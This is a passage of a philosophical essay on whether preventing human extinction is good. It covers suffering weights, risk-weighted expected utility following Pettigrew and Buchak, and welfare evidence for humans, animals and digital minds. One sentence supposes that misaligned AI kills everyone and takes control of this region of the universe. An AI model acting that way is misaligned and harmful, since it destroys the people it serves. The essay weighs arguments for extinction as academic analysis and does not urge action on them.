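Surveys of ordinary intuitions don't help much in deciding how much weight to give suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied how people without philosophical training compare populations. A commenter on a forum post about the study, *The psychology of population ethics*, notes that participants gave suffering more weight than happiness but also thought it good to create neutral lives, which the commenter considers inconsistent.

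### Views on which new happy lives are no gain

A commenter raised the procreation asymmetry against Lewis's person-affecting estimate. On this view, new miserable lives count as a loss and new happy ones are neutral, which seems to make the long-term part of the valuation zero at best. In the running example, suppose that 1% of the 10^16 future life-years belong to people whose lives are as bad as an ordinary life today is good. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points then does 10^11 life-years' worth of harm in the long term, against a benefit of 4×10^8 life-years to people alive now. The harm exceeds the benefit whenever the miserable share is above 0.004%.

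Mogensen objects that this argument relies on the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to deny that. If one person has a welfare of 5, adding a second person at 1 is neutral, so the result isn't worse. Having both people at 4 would be better than having one at 5 and the other at 1, because the total is higher and they are equal. A world with two people at 4 is therefore no worse than a world with one person at 5, so adding a person, though neutral in itself, can offset the original person's loss.

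Happy lives can offset miserable ones in the same way. Adding two people at welfare level 1 to the original person is neutral. Lowering one of them to −1 and raising the other to 5 is plausibly an improvement, because the gain is twice the loss. Adding one life at −1 and one at 5 is therefore not worse than adding neither. So the asymmetry doesn't imply that extinction is better whenever some future lives will be miserable.

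It doesn't support survival either, because neutral additions can absorb benefits as well as losses. If the original person gained 1 and a new person were added with a welfare of 1, the result would not be better than before. Likewise, the neutral lives that follow might absorb the benefit of survival to people alive now. The value assigned to the long-term future would then be neither positive, negative nor exactly zero, and there might be no fact about whether reducing extinction risk was an improvement.

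### Averaging in a crowded universe

Average utilitarians rank worlds by average welfare, so the size of the future might seem not to matter to them. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that it matters a great deal if the universe already contains enough other beings. Let the background population be everyone who exists whatever we do, such as animals that lived long ago or aliens out of reach. If it has *n* members with average welfare *c*, adding *F* future people with average welfare *f* changes the overall average by

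*F* × (*f* − *c*) / (*n* + *F*).

When the background population is small, the change is close to *f* − *c*, regardless of the number of future people. When the background is much larger than *F*, the change is close to *F* × (*f* − *c*) / *n*, which grows in proportion to the number of future people. In that second case, average utilitarians should in practice rank options as if they held a critical-level view with the background average as the critical level.

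The background population is probably large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 6.6×10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and that about 5×10^20 vertebrates have lived across 500 million years. They compare saving a future of 10^17 people at a welfare of 2 with raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. On the averaging view, saving the future is about twice as valuable as helping present people if there is no background population, and about 40 million times as valuable if there are 10^20 background beings with an average welfare of zero. The second ratio is almost exactly the one the critical-level view gives.

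The sign therefore depends on beings who have nothing to do with the decision. If wild animals make up most of the background population and their lives are slightly bad, a human future that is bad, but less bad, counts as a gain. If happy alien civilisations make up most of it, a good human future could count as a loss. Parfit thought such results discredited averaging. He imagined a world where tyrants torture nearly everyone and new children would suffer slightly less than their parents. Averaging implies that having those children is an improvement. Mogensen, who worked on the Caviola study, reports that participants often agreed with this implication when they compared concrete examples like Parfit's. When asked about it in the abstract, they leaned towards disagreeing, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

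An average utilitarian could ignore everyone they can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this means approving of an act that improves the part of the universe one can affect but makes the universe as a whole worse.

### When someone is unsure which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these theories. A common proposal is to take the expected value across theories, with one's credence in each as its probability. Suppose that *G*/*B* is 10, with *B* at 1, and that someone has 90% credence in a weight of 1 and 10% in a weight of 100. Survival is worth +9 if the weight is 1 and −90 if it is 100, so the total is

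0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−90) = 8.1 − 9 = −0.9.

A view that this person considers quite unlikely reverses the sign of the result. They are in effect giving suffering an average weight of 10.9, just above the threshold of 10.

Mogensen notes that moral uncertainty tends to push valuations of survival downwards, because most plausible alternatives to the total view imply a lower value for survival. Hardly anyone thinks that happiness matters more than suffering, or that inequality is good in itself. He knows of no plausible view that adds up lives independently and has a negative critical level. Someone with 80% credence in the total view and 20% in a critical level of 20 should act roughly as if the critical level were 4.

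But these calculations assume a way of comparing units of value across theories, and the earlier result of −0.9 depends entirely on that assumption. It treats a unit of happiness as equally valuable on both theories, which makes survival matter far more on the suffering-focused theory. We could just as well treat a unit of suffering as equally bad on both theories and count happiness for a hundredth as much on the suffering-focused one. Survival would then be worth 10/100 − 1 = −0.9 on that theory, instead of −90. A person who held the theory would make the same choices under either description, so their choices can't show which is correct.

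MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose comparing moral theories that share no natural unit by rescaling them so that the values of the available options have the same variance under each theory. If the only options are survival and extinction, every theory then has the same amount at stake, so the method selects the option ranked higher by the theories with more combined credence.

| What the theories share | Value if *w* = 1 | Value if *w* = 100 | Total with 10% credence in *w* = 100 | Credence in *w* = 100 that turns the total negative |
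|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of happiness | +9 | −90 | −0.9 | above 9% |
| The disvalue of suffering | +9 | −0.9 | +8.01 | above 91% |
| The amount at stake | +1 | −1 | +0.8 | above 50% |

The choice of common unit matters even more for views on which nothing outweighs extreme suffering. If happiness is the common unit, the disvalue of that suffering is infinite, so any nonzero credence in such a view makes the total negative. If suffering is the common unit, the view gives happiness no weight, and 10% credence in it lowers the total only from 9 to 8.

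Greaves and Ord have argued that large populations favour the total view under moral uncertainty, because the stakes grow with population on the total view but not on averaging views. This argument doesn't help in choosing a suffering weight, because the stakes on a total view grow just as fast with *w* at 100 as with *w* at 1. Making the future larger therefore doesn't change any threshold in the table.

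## How aversion to the worst outcomes changes the result

A person can weigh happiness and suffering equally, accept all of the optimists' probabilities, and still rank extinction above survival. They will do so if they are so averse to risk that they would rather give up the chance of a wonderful future than accept the danger of a terrible one. Expected value can't represent this attitude, because it weights each outcome by its probability alone.

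### Weighting outcomes by their rank

Risk-weighted expected utility is the best-known theory that can represent it. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed it from earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and works upwards, adding the gain from each outcome to the next best one. Before adding each gain, it multiplies it by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

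value = worst outcome + sum over each step up of *r*(probability of doing at least that well) × (gain from that step).

If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value, but if *r* squares them, every step up from the worst outcome counts for less.

Suppose survival is worth +10 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.2, and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 4. The probability of getting at least 0 is 0.8, and the probability of getting +10 is 0.6. Squaring these gives 0.64 and 0.36, so the risk-weighted value is

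−10 + 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 10 = −10 + 6.4 + 3.6 = 0.

The good future is three times as likely as the bad one, but at this level of aversion to the worst outcomes, each has a weight of 0.36. Any stronger aversion makes survival worse than extinction.

A suffering weight of 3 would also bring the value in this example to zero, but it differs from risk aversion when nothing is uncertain. If a future were certain to hold three units of happiness for each unit of suffering, a weight above 3 would make it bad, while risk aversion wouldn't change its value. Risk-weighting also differs from the worst-case rule for imprecise credences, since it applies even when the probabilities are known exactly.

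The table uses probabilities raised to a power *k*, where a higher *k* means more aversion to the worst outcomes. The last column is for a case with only two possible futures, one as bad as the other is good.

| *k* | Certain amount worth the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing | Value of survival in the example | Probability of a good future at which survival breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
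| 1 | 50 | +4 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 35 | +1.8 | 63% |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 71% |
| 2.6 | 17 | −1.7 | 76% |

Buchak thinks it can be reasonable to care about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half, but that this is close to the limit. That ratio corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6.

Risk aversion therefore undermines the idea that a future with even odds of being good or bad can be ignored. With *k* at 2 and a 50% chance of each future, the 10^16 life-years of the running example are worth −5×10^15, and the 4×10^11 life-years remaining to everyone now alive are far too few to offset this. Symmetric ignorance, which leaves a risk-neutral decision maker with only present people to count, gives a risk-averse one a strong reason to think survival bad.

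### Pettigrew's argument

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised this problem for longtermists in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) and published a revised version in *The Monist* as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024). He once argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak disputes this claim in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew agrees with her that rationality permits many attitudes to risk.

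Pettigrew gives the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50, but choosing the first seems rational. Pettigrew thinks a utilitarian can choose in the same way. Utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are best, and a separate theory has to specify how to pursue them under uncertainty.

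His model has four possible futures, valued in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, give to one that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. In expected value, lowering the risk is worth about a billion happy life-years. With *k* at 1.5, the order reverses, and giving to the charity that raises the risk ranks first. Mogensen calculates that in this model extinction ranks above survival whenever *k* exceeds about 1.38.

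The reversal depends on how unlikely the long happy future is. Raising its probability of one in 100,000 to the power of 1.5 cuts its weight by a factor of about 300, while the weight of the miserable future rises by half. In the next table, the happy future is still 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but both are more likely than before. A value of 1 equals the worth of the long happy future, and futures other than these two count as zero.

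| Chance of the happy future | Chance of the miserable future | Survival, *k* = 1 | Survival, *k* = 1.5 | Survival, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | +0.0000099 | −0.00000012 | −0.0000002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | +0.00099 | +0.000017 | −0.000019 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | +0.099 | +0.03 | +0.008 |

Someone who gives a wonderful future a one-in-ten chance can therefore be fairly risk-averse and still favour survival. The argument weakens estimates much more when they get most of their value from a small chance of an enormous future, such as Greaves and MacAskill's 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way.

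Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any initial probability of extinction when *k* is at least 1.5. Art, science and other achievements could restore the case for survival if they add value beyond the pleasure they bring, but they would have to multiply the value of the happy future by about 2.5 when *k* is 1.5 and by about 8 when it is 1.6. But if both charities also spend money on improving the futures in which humanity survives, the charity that prevents extinction soon comes out ahead when *k* is 1.5, although a more risk-averse donor would still choose the other.

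So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to continue up a dangerous section. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would go on. He infers that anyone whose choices could harm others should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious. Experiments suggest that most people are risk-averse, and he expects that to continue, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to act as a risk-averse one would.

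Buchak's own, stricter principle is that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse one within reason. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because it would forbid taking a risk for someone with only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting. A government may also build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable citizens are cautious enough to oppose them.

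Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone work towards extinction. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about the overall conclusion, and he hopes readers will neither redirect their donations nor abandon effective altruism. He presents the argument as a problem for longtermists, who should be able to say which premise is wrong if they find the conclusion unacceptable.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

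One reply is that altruists have no reason to adopt other people's risk attitudes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that if a person's risk attitude is just their own judgement about how to pursue their goals, an altruist who wants to benefit them has little reason to follow it, unless the altruist is their legal proxy or elected representative.

If it instead reflects what is in the person's best interest, respecting it can conflict with impartiality. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh compare two policies that affect only Ann and Bob:

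| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

The entries in the table are benefits. Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her the small benefit. Bob prefers it too, because he will probably get nothing either way and would rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. Risk-weighted theory allows one person to have both preferences. But whichever column turns out to be the actual outcome, the two policies give the same benefits to the same number of people and differ only in who gets them. An impartial policy-maker should therefore be indifferent, although Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy.

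Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a similar case against Pettigrew. The reason for deferring to people's risk attitudes seems to be respect for them, and a policy-maker who ignored what both people wanted would not be respecting them. But concern for good outcomes alone can't explain a preference for the first policy, since the outcomes are equally good. So the principle behind the climbers case seems to belong to a morality of respect for persons, while Pettigrew's argument is aimed at people who care only about how good the outcomes are.

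Pettigrew answers that the choice of a risk function needs justifying to others, but the final decision does not. Morality determines how good each outcome is and evidence determines the probabilities, but neither determines how cautious to be, so the people affected should have a say in that. Mogensen replies that a pure consequentialist still has no reason to give them a say. He also doubts that Ann and Bob would feel respected if they learned that the policy-maker had used their shared attitude to risk to choose the policy neither wanted.

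The climbers case is weaker evidence than it looks. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to serious risks without their consent would more naturally explain why many people want the leader to turn back, though they don't claim such a duty exists. The duty would also explain why it seems acceptable for a doctor to perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is. It would also explain why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, a case Pettigrew handles by restricting his principle to choices that could cause harm.

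These replies mainly weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of others. Someone who is risk-averse and applies that attitude to moral choices can accept all of the replies.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

Decisions about extinction also affect who will exist, and the people who might exist could have different attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman choosing when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. A different child, born in her thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude favours the certain life and the second child's favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

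She could instead judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, but this also has odd results. Suppose two possible children face the same gamble, and one would grow up cautious in a suburb and the other bold in a city centre. The bold child values the gamble more highly, so by this standard the parent should move to the city even if life there is slightly worse for a child in every outcome.

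Pettigrew partly anticipates this difficulty, saying that we should be risk-averse if every population that might exist would be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be, and point out that the puzzles return if some are more cautious than others. But small differences in caution should matter only when the options are close, so Pettigrew's condition may be good enough if people remain broadly as they are now. It is much less reliable over a billion years, or for digital minds whose designers can choose their attitudes to risk.

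Mogensen finds a deeper problem in combining people's own valuations of a gamble. A gamble has a risk-weighted value for a person only if they have some level of welfare in every outcome, and they have none in outcomes where they never exist. Nearly everyone who might live in the long-term future is absent from some outcomes. One could value the gamble separately for each possible population and then combine the results, but in an example Mogensen gives, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome then lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56. Pettigrew's method avoids this by adding up welfare within each outcome before applying the risk function, but it then faces the objection about Ann and Bob.

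### When extinction is also a gamble

The remaining replies apply even to someone who is simply risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that if the chance of a miserable future falls by a given amount, it is better for a mediocre or happy future to become more likely than for extinction to. This holds for every attitude to risk, so risk aversion alone supports improving the future at least as much as it supports extinction.

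They also show that risk-weighting can discourage people from keeping useful options open. Suppose that civilisations on two planets will share the same fate, either a dystopia worth −100 on each planet, with probability 0.3, or a utopia worth +100 on each, with probability 0.7. With *k* at 2, the gamble is worth −2 on a single planet, so a risk-averse humanity would choose extinction. It could die out now and leave the other planet to its gamble, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation there as well. Waiting scores −15.5, against −2 for dying out at once, even though waiting seems better for anyone who thinks the gamble unacceptable. It scores worse because the chance of a neutral outcome reduces the weight of utopia from 0.49 to 0.12, but the weight of dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. This is a serious problem for the theory, because it leads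 risk-averse people to refuse a chance to stop a gamble they object to.

In Pettigrew's model, extinction also carries almost no risk. Mogensen objects that this is true only if human welfare is all that counts. If misaligned AI killed everyone, it might go on to control this region of the universe, and its values would be harder to predict than ours. A cautious person might then see human survival as the safer choice.

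Even if extinction left nothing behind, welfare elsewhere in the universe would still be uncertain, and that uncertainty changes the risk-weighted comparison. In the earlier example, survival was worth exactly 0 with *k* at 2. If the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 whatever happens to humanity, the risk-weighted value of everything is about −41.8 with survival and −44.4 with extinction, so survival is better by 2.7. With *k* at 3, including the rest of the universe moves survival from 2.7 worse than extinction to 1.9 better. Which outcomes rank as worst now depends mostly on the state of the rest of the universe, so a bad human future gets less extra weight.

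Mogensen adds this kind of uncertainty to Pettigrew's model, with a 60% chance that welfare elsewhere is zero and a 20% chance each that it is +10^25 or −10^25. Survival then ranks above extinction for whole-number values of *k* up to 21, far above Buchak's limit. He calls these assumptions very crude. The reply also works only for people averse to a bad universe. Someone averse to making things worse by their own choice would compare only the differences their choice makes, so welfare elsewhere would not affect their ranking.

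Rejecting Buchak's theory doesn't guarantee neutrality about risk either. Mogensen points out that when a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the standard axioms of expected utility require utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare has no such limits, so utility can't keep rising in proportion to it. One natural utility function is S-shaped, flattening out for extremely good and extremely bad worlds. Someone with this function is risk-averse if the universe as a whole is better than nothing and risk-seeking if it is worse. How they should value a gamble on humanity's survival could then depend on whether life elsewhere is mostly happy, unless the curve bends so gradually that it is nearly straight over the whole difference humanity's future could make.

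## What present evidence says about future welfare

Applying suffering weights and attitudes to risk requires a forecast of future welfare, and the simplest way to make one is to measure how well beings live today and project that forward. Researchers know a fair amount about how people feel, much less about animals, and next to nothing about digital minds. Digital minds may far outnumber people in the long-term future, so the best evidence could cover only a small part of future welfare.

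### How people rate their lives

Each year, the Gallup World Poll asks roughly 1,000 people in most countries to rate their lives from 0, the worst life they could have, to 10, the best. In 2024 the median score across countries was 5.9, according to Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*. Gallup counts people as suffering if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years at 4 or below. In the median country, 7% of adults did so, down from 12% in 2014.

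Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, compared ladder scores from 2023–2025 with those from 2006–2010. Scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. In Western industrial countries, scores mostly fell, with fifteen significant drops and four significant gains.

The data on people's emotions are less encouraging. Gallup also asks what people felt during much of the previous day. In 2025, 38% reported worry, 36% stress and 33% physical pain, according to Gallup's *State of the World’s Emotional Health 2026* (2026). Since 2006, pain has risen by ten percentage points, and worry and sadness by eight each. Enjoyment has fallen, though more people now say they learned or did something interesting. Good feelings are still common. In 2024, 73% of people reported enjoyment and 73% had smiled or laughed, according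 to Gallup figures in Newsreel Asia's *Report Shows Emotional Distress Rising Worldwide*.

Helliwell and colleagues find that positive emotions are about twice as frequent as negative ones. But the survey questions are yes-or-no, so mild worry counts the same as terror. If the negative emotions were on average more than twice as intense, they would outweigh the positive ones. The index of negative emotions also covers only worry, sadness and anger, and leaves out pain.

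Over the past two decades, people in most countries have come to rate their lives more highly while feeling bad more often. This is progress if welfare consists in being satisfied with one's life, but it may be decline if welfare consists in how one feels. Income shows a similar split. Across countries, Helliwell and colleagues find that a tenfold difference in income goes with a difference of about 0.7 points on the ladder, holding health, social support and several other factors fixed, but with no detectable difference in positive or negative emotions. Having someone to count on and feeling free to choose one's life do predict better emotions. These are correlations between national averages, but they are a reason to doubt that economic growth alone would make future people feel better.

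### Where zero lies on the scale

A score of 5.9 doesn't show that a life is good on balance, because nobody knows which score is neutral. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The table applies some of these estimates, and the midpoint of the scale, to the ladder. Its last column shows how many of 147 countries had a 2023–2025 average below each neutral point.

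| Neutral point | Where it comes from | Value of a year at 5.9 | Countries below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | Level at which 70 people in Ghana and Kenya thought life worse than dying | +5.3 | 0 |
| 2.82 | Average of the eight estimates | +3.1 | 1 |
| 5 | Middle of the scale | +0.9 | 46 |
| 6.05 | Lowest level at which 101 people would accept an extra year of life | −0.15 | 82 |

Only Afghanistan, at 1.4, falls below 2.82. If the neutral point were 5, the average life in India, Nigeria and Ethiopia would be bad, and saving a typical person there would count as a harm. Most people will think 5 is too high. But if the neutral point were 0, no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony. The 6.05 comes from a scale that mixed pain, pleasure and happiness, so it applies only roughly to the ladder.

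Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, and the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. People can sincerely give both answers, since those who are dissatisfied with their lives may still want to go on living because they have plans or others depend on them.

Applying the total view requires knowing the welfare level above which adding a life makes the world better, which could be higher than the level below which someone would rather die. A survey asked 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the United Kingdom about both saving people from dying and saving them from non-existence. The neutral points were 2.39 and 2.54 respectively, so either ordinary people see little difference between the two levels or the questions did not capture it.

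Dupret and Plant doubt that one neutral point fits every measure of welfare. If welfare is happiness, the natural neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale. If it is life satisfaction, people may be entitled to decide for themselves when their lives are worth continuing.

The running example measures future welfare in ordinary present-day years, so it assumes that such a year is good. Seven of the eight estimates support that assumption, but they disagree on how good the year is. The closer the neutral point is to the average of 5.9, the smaller the decline that would make an average life bad.

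### Asking people in the moment

When people look back on an experience, its last and most intense moments have too much influence on how they rate it, according to *Measuring affect dynamics*. Experience sampling avoids this by asking people at intervals during the day how they feel at that moment. When asked this way, people report mixed emotions about a third of the time, which makes it hard to sort moments into good and bad.

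One American study that Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite found an average happiness of 65 out of 100, which is well above neutral if 50 is the neutral point.

An unpublished study by Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene is less reassuring. They asked people at random times whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if it would still get done. Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* quotes the results from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Participants would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants the bad outweighed the good. The sample was richer and better educated than average.

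If bad experiences cancel 60% of the good ones, there are about 1.7 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Weighting suffering more than 1.7 times as heavily as happiness would then make the average life in this fairly privileged sample bad, and MacAskill weights it at least 4 times as heavily. But if the 60% already reflects how much people mind their bad hours compared with how much they enjoy their good ones, adding a further weight could count the same thing twice, so it needs a separate moral justification.

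Surveys also provide little evidence about the worst lives. Prisoners make up about 0.7% of Americans and homeless people about 0.17%, and the skipping study represented neither group. This gap hardly affects an average, but someone who thinks extreme suffering matters most needs to know about these people.

### Animals, and why the choice of weight flips the sign

Brauner and Grosse-Holz project today's world into space, leaving out digital minds, and animals have a large effect on the result. Their animal counts are several years old and useful only for scale. For each human there were three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 vertebrates, and between 10^8 and 10^10 insects and spiders.

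They judge that farmed animals' lives are probably bad on average. By their figures, 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. Farmers often confine pigs and hens so tightly that the animals can barely move for weeks, and chickens bred to grow fast may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't support their weight. Experts disagree about how well particular animals live. One book they cite rates the lives of pigs and caged hens as bad, but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and even meat chickens as good.

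The evidence on wild animals is more discouraging. Most belong to small species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early and painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most welfarist views would probably count wild animals' total welfare as negative, and more negative the more weight they give small animals. Nobody has measured whether insects can suffer, or how much they can suffer in such short lives.

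Their model gives space settlement a positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative value if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and a small insect's about 10^5, so it takes a million insects to match one person under the first rule and a thousand under the second. Taking the square root shrinks the largest gaps most, so it shifts weight from humans to the smallest animals, which are also by far the most numerous.

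In the next table, each human life is worth +1, and each insect life is worth −1 multiplied by the insect's moral weight relative to a human.

| Insects per human | Total per human, by neuron count | Total per human, by square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.9999 | +0.9 |
| 10^5 | +0.9 | −99 |
| 10^8 | −99 | about −100,000 |

People outweigh insects on both rules if there are fewer than a thousand insects per person, and on only one rule if there are between a thousand and a million. Today's ratio is at least 10^8, so insects outweigh people on both. On these figures, a positive result requires either far fewer insects per person than now or insect lives that are only slightly bad. If an insect's life were a hundredth as bad, the two thresholds would rise to 100,000 and 100 million.

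Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of animals to humans to fall. They also warn that the result could reverse again if any of several inputs they have little confidence in changed, including that ratio, the moral weight of insects, and the chance that people will one day improve wild animals' lives.

Farmed land animals affect this calculation much less. Even if all of them were chickens, with about 200 million neurons each, four would together count for less than a hundredth of a person when weighted by neuron count, and just under a fifth when weighted by the square root of neuron count. Even with the square-root weighting, the four chickens' lives would have to be more than five times as bad, per unit of weight, as a human life is good to cancel out that human life.

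Neither rule is based on measurements of how strongly animals feel. Another approach weights animals by the probability that they are conscious, which the funder Open Philanthropy put at 80% for cows. An insect with a 1% chance of being conscious would then count for a hundredth of a person, 10,000 times its weight by neuron count. This could exaggerate what insects contribute, because the probability that a creature feels something doesn't measure how much it feels.

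These weights may matter less than whether settlers would take wildlife with them. If settlers lived in artificial habitats or were digital, the number of insects per person could be close to zero, and humans would then outweigh animals under every rule considered here.

### What experts expect for digital minds

Nobody can yet measure the welfare of a digital mind, so the available evidence is expert opinion. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds that are capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

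In one question, participants rated the net welfare they expected across all digital minds ten years after the first one, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median of the 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20% of those who answered expected net welfare to be negative.

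A mean of 4.4 suggests mild optimism at most. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, so even in a random sample of 52 people that mean would be barely distinguishable from neutral. This sample wasn't random, and Caviola and Saad warn that it probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. It is unclear which way this biases the mean, since the subject attracts both people who hope for vast numbers of happy minds and people who fear mass mistreatment.

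The scale also has no fixed unit, so the mean isn't an expected value, and a few very bad outcomes could still outweigh many mildly good ones.

The participants' reasons may be more useful than their scores. Besides the familiar hope that designers would make digital minds happy, optimists suggested that happier minds might sell better and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own bad experiences. Pessimists had the familiar fear that designers would neglect welfare, but they also pointed to the lack of legal protection and to users who might not believe the systems could feel anything.

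Some participants worried mainly about training, which may involve sharp punishment signals. Others suggested that training might contain most of the intense experiences, because a system doing routine work afterwards might feel very little. If so, observing released systems would be a poor way to judge digital welfare. The median participant, however, expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before release.

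The median participant in the survey thought digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion humans within ten. The average estimates were much longer, at 89 and 498 years, even excluding participants who answered "never".

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. He estimates demand from the likely uses of such systems and supply from trends in computer chips.

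In Shiller's median scenario, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in games. The expected total, however, comes mostly from unlikely scenarios with enormous populations, made up mainly of office workers and participants in simulations. Demand for companions is tied to the number of people, but demand for workers and simulated populations has no such limit. An expected-value calculation therefore gives most weight to the minds that pessimists worry about most and that users would encounter least.

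### Which findings would change the estimate most

The expert survey covers only the first ten years of digital minds, a hundred-thousandth of a million-year future. Human data don't reach much further. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a projection from today's world uses about 200 years of industrial history to predict what may be 500 million years on Earth alone, and much longer elsewhere. The first decade of digital minds could still matter a great deal if its laws and habits lasted, but the survey doesn't show that they would.

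A rough calculation shows where better evidence would help most. It counts one year of human life as +1, sets the neutral point at 2.82, and estimates how much each uncertain quantity could add or subtract. It uses a ratio of 125, which is the survey's trillion human-equivalents divided by today's eight billion people, and an invented range for digital welfare.

| Uncertain quantity | Range | Contribution per year of human life |
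|---|---|---|
| Neutral point for humans | 2.82 to 6.05 | +1 to −0.05 |
| Weight of insects, at 10^5 per human | Neuron count or square root | −0.1 to −100 |
| Average welfare of digital minds, at 125 human-equivalents per human | +0.5 to −0.5 | +62.5 to −62.5 |

Another decade of Gallup polls would hardly change this total. Digital minds would cancel out all human welfare if their average welfare were −0.008, which is too slight an unhappiness for any questionnaire to detect. It would be most valuable to learn whether AI systems can feel anything. If they can't and never will, the third row drops out and the human and animal evidence matters much more. If they can, the next question is whether distress helps them learn or work, because much of the pessimistic case depends on that.

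Discoveries of this sort would also stay relevant for longer than any average. People's satisfaction today depends on their income, health and governments, all of which will change, whereas a finding that minds can learn from mistakes without suffering would be as relevant in a million years as it is now. Human data could become far more relevant if future digital minds were copies of human brains, which would presumably start out with human pains and pleasures. The survey's participants considered brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. Human surveys provide very little evidence about the feelings of such systems, if they have any.

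## What would replace humanity, and which futures are saved

The value of preventing human extinction depends on both how good humanity's future would be and what would replace it. Even a bad human future is worth preserving if its replacement would be worse, so a perfect forecast of human welfare would not be enough to determine that value.

The forecast may also need adjusting. It averages over all possible worlds, including many that were never in danger, and the worlds that do need saving may have worse prospects than the rest.

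### What might follow extinction

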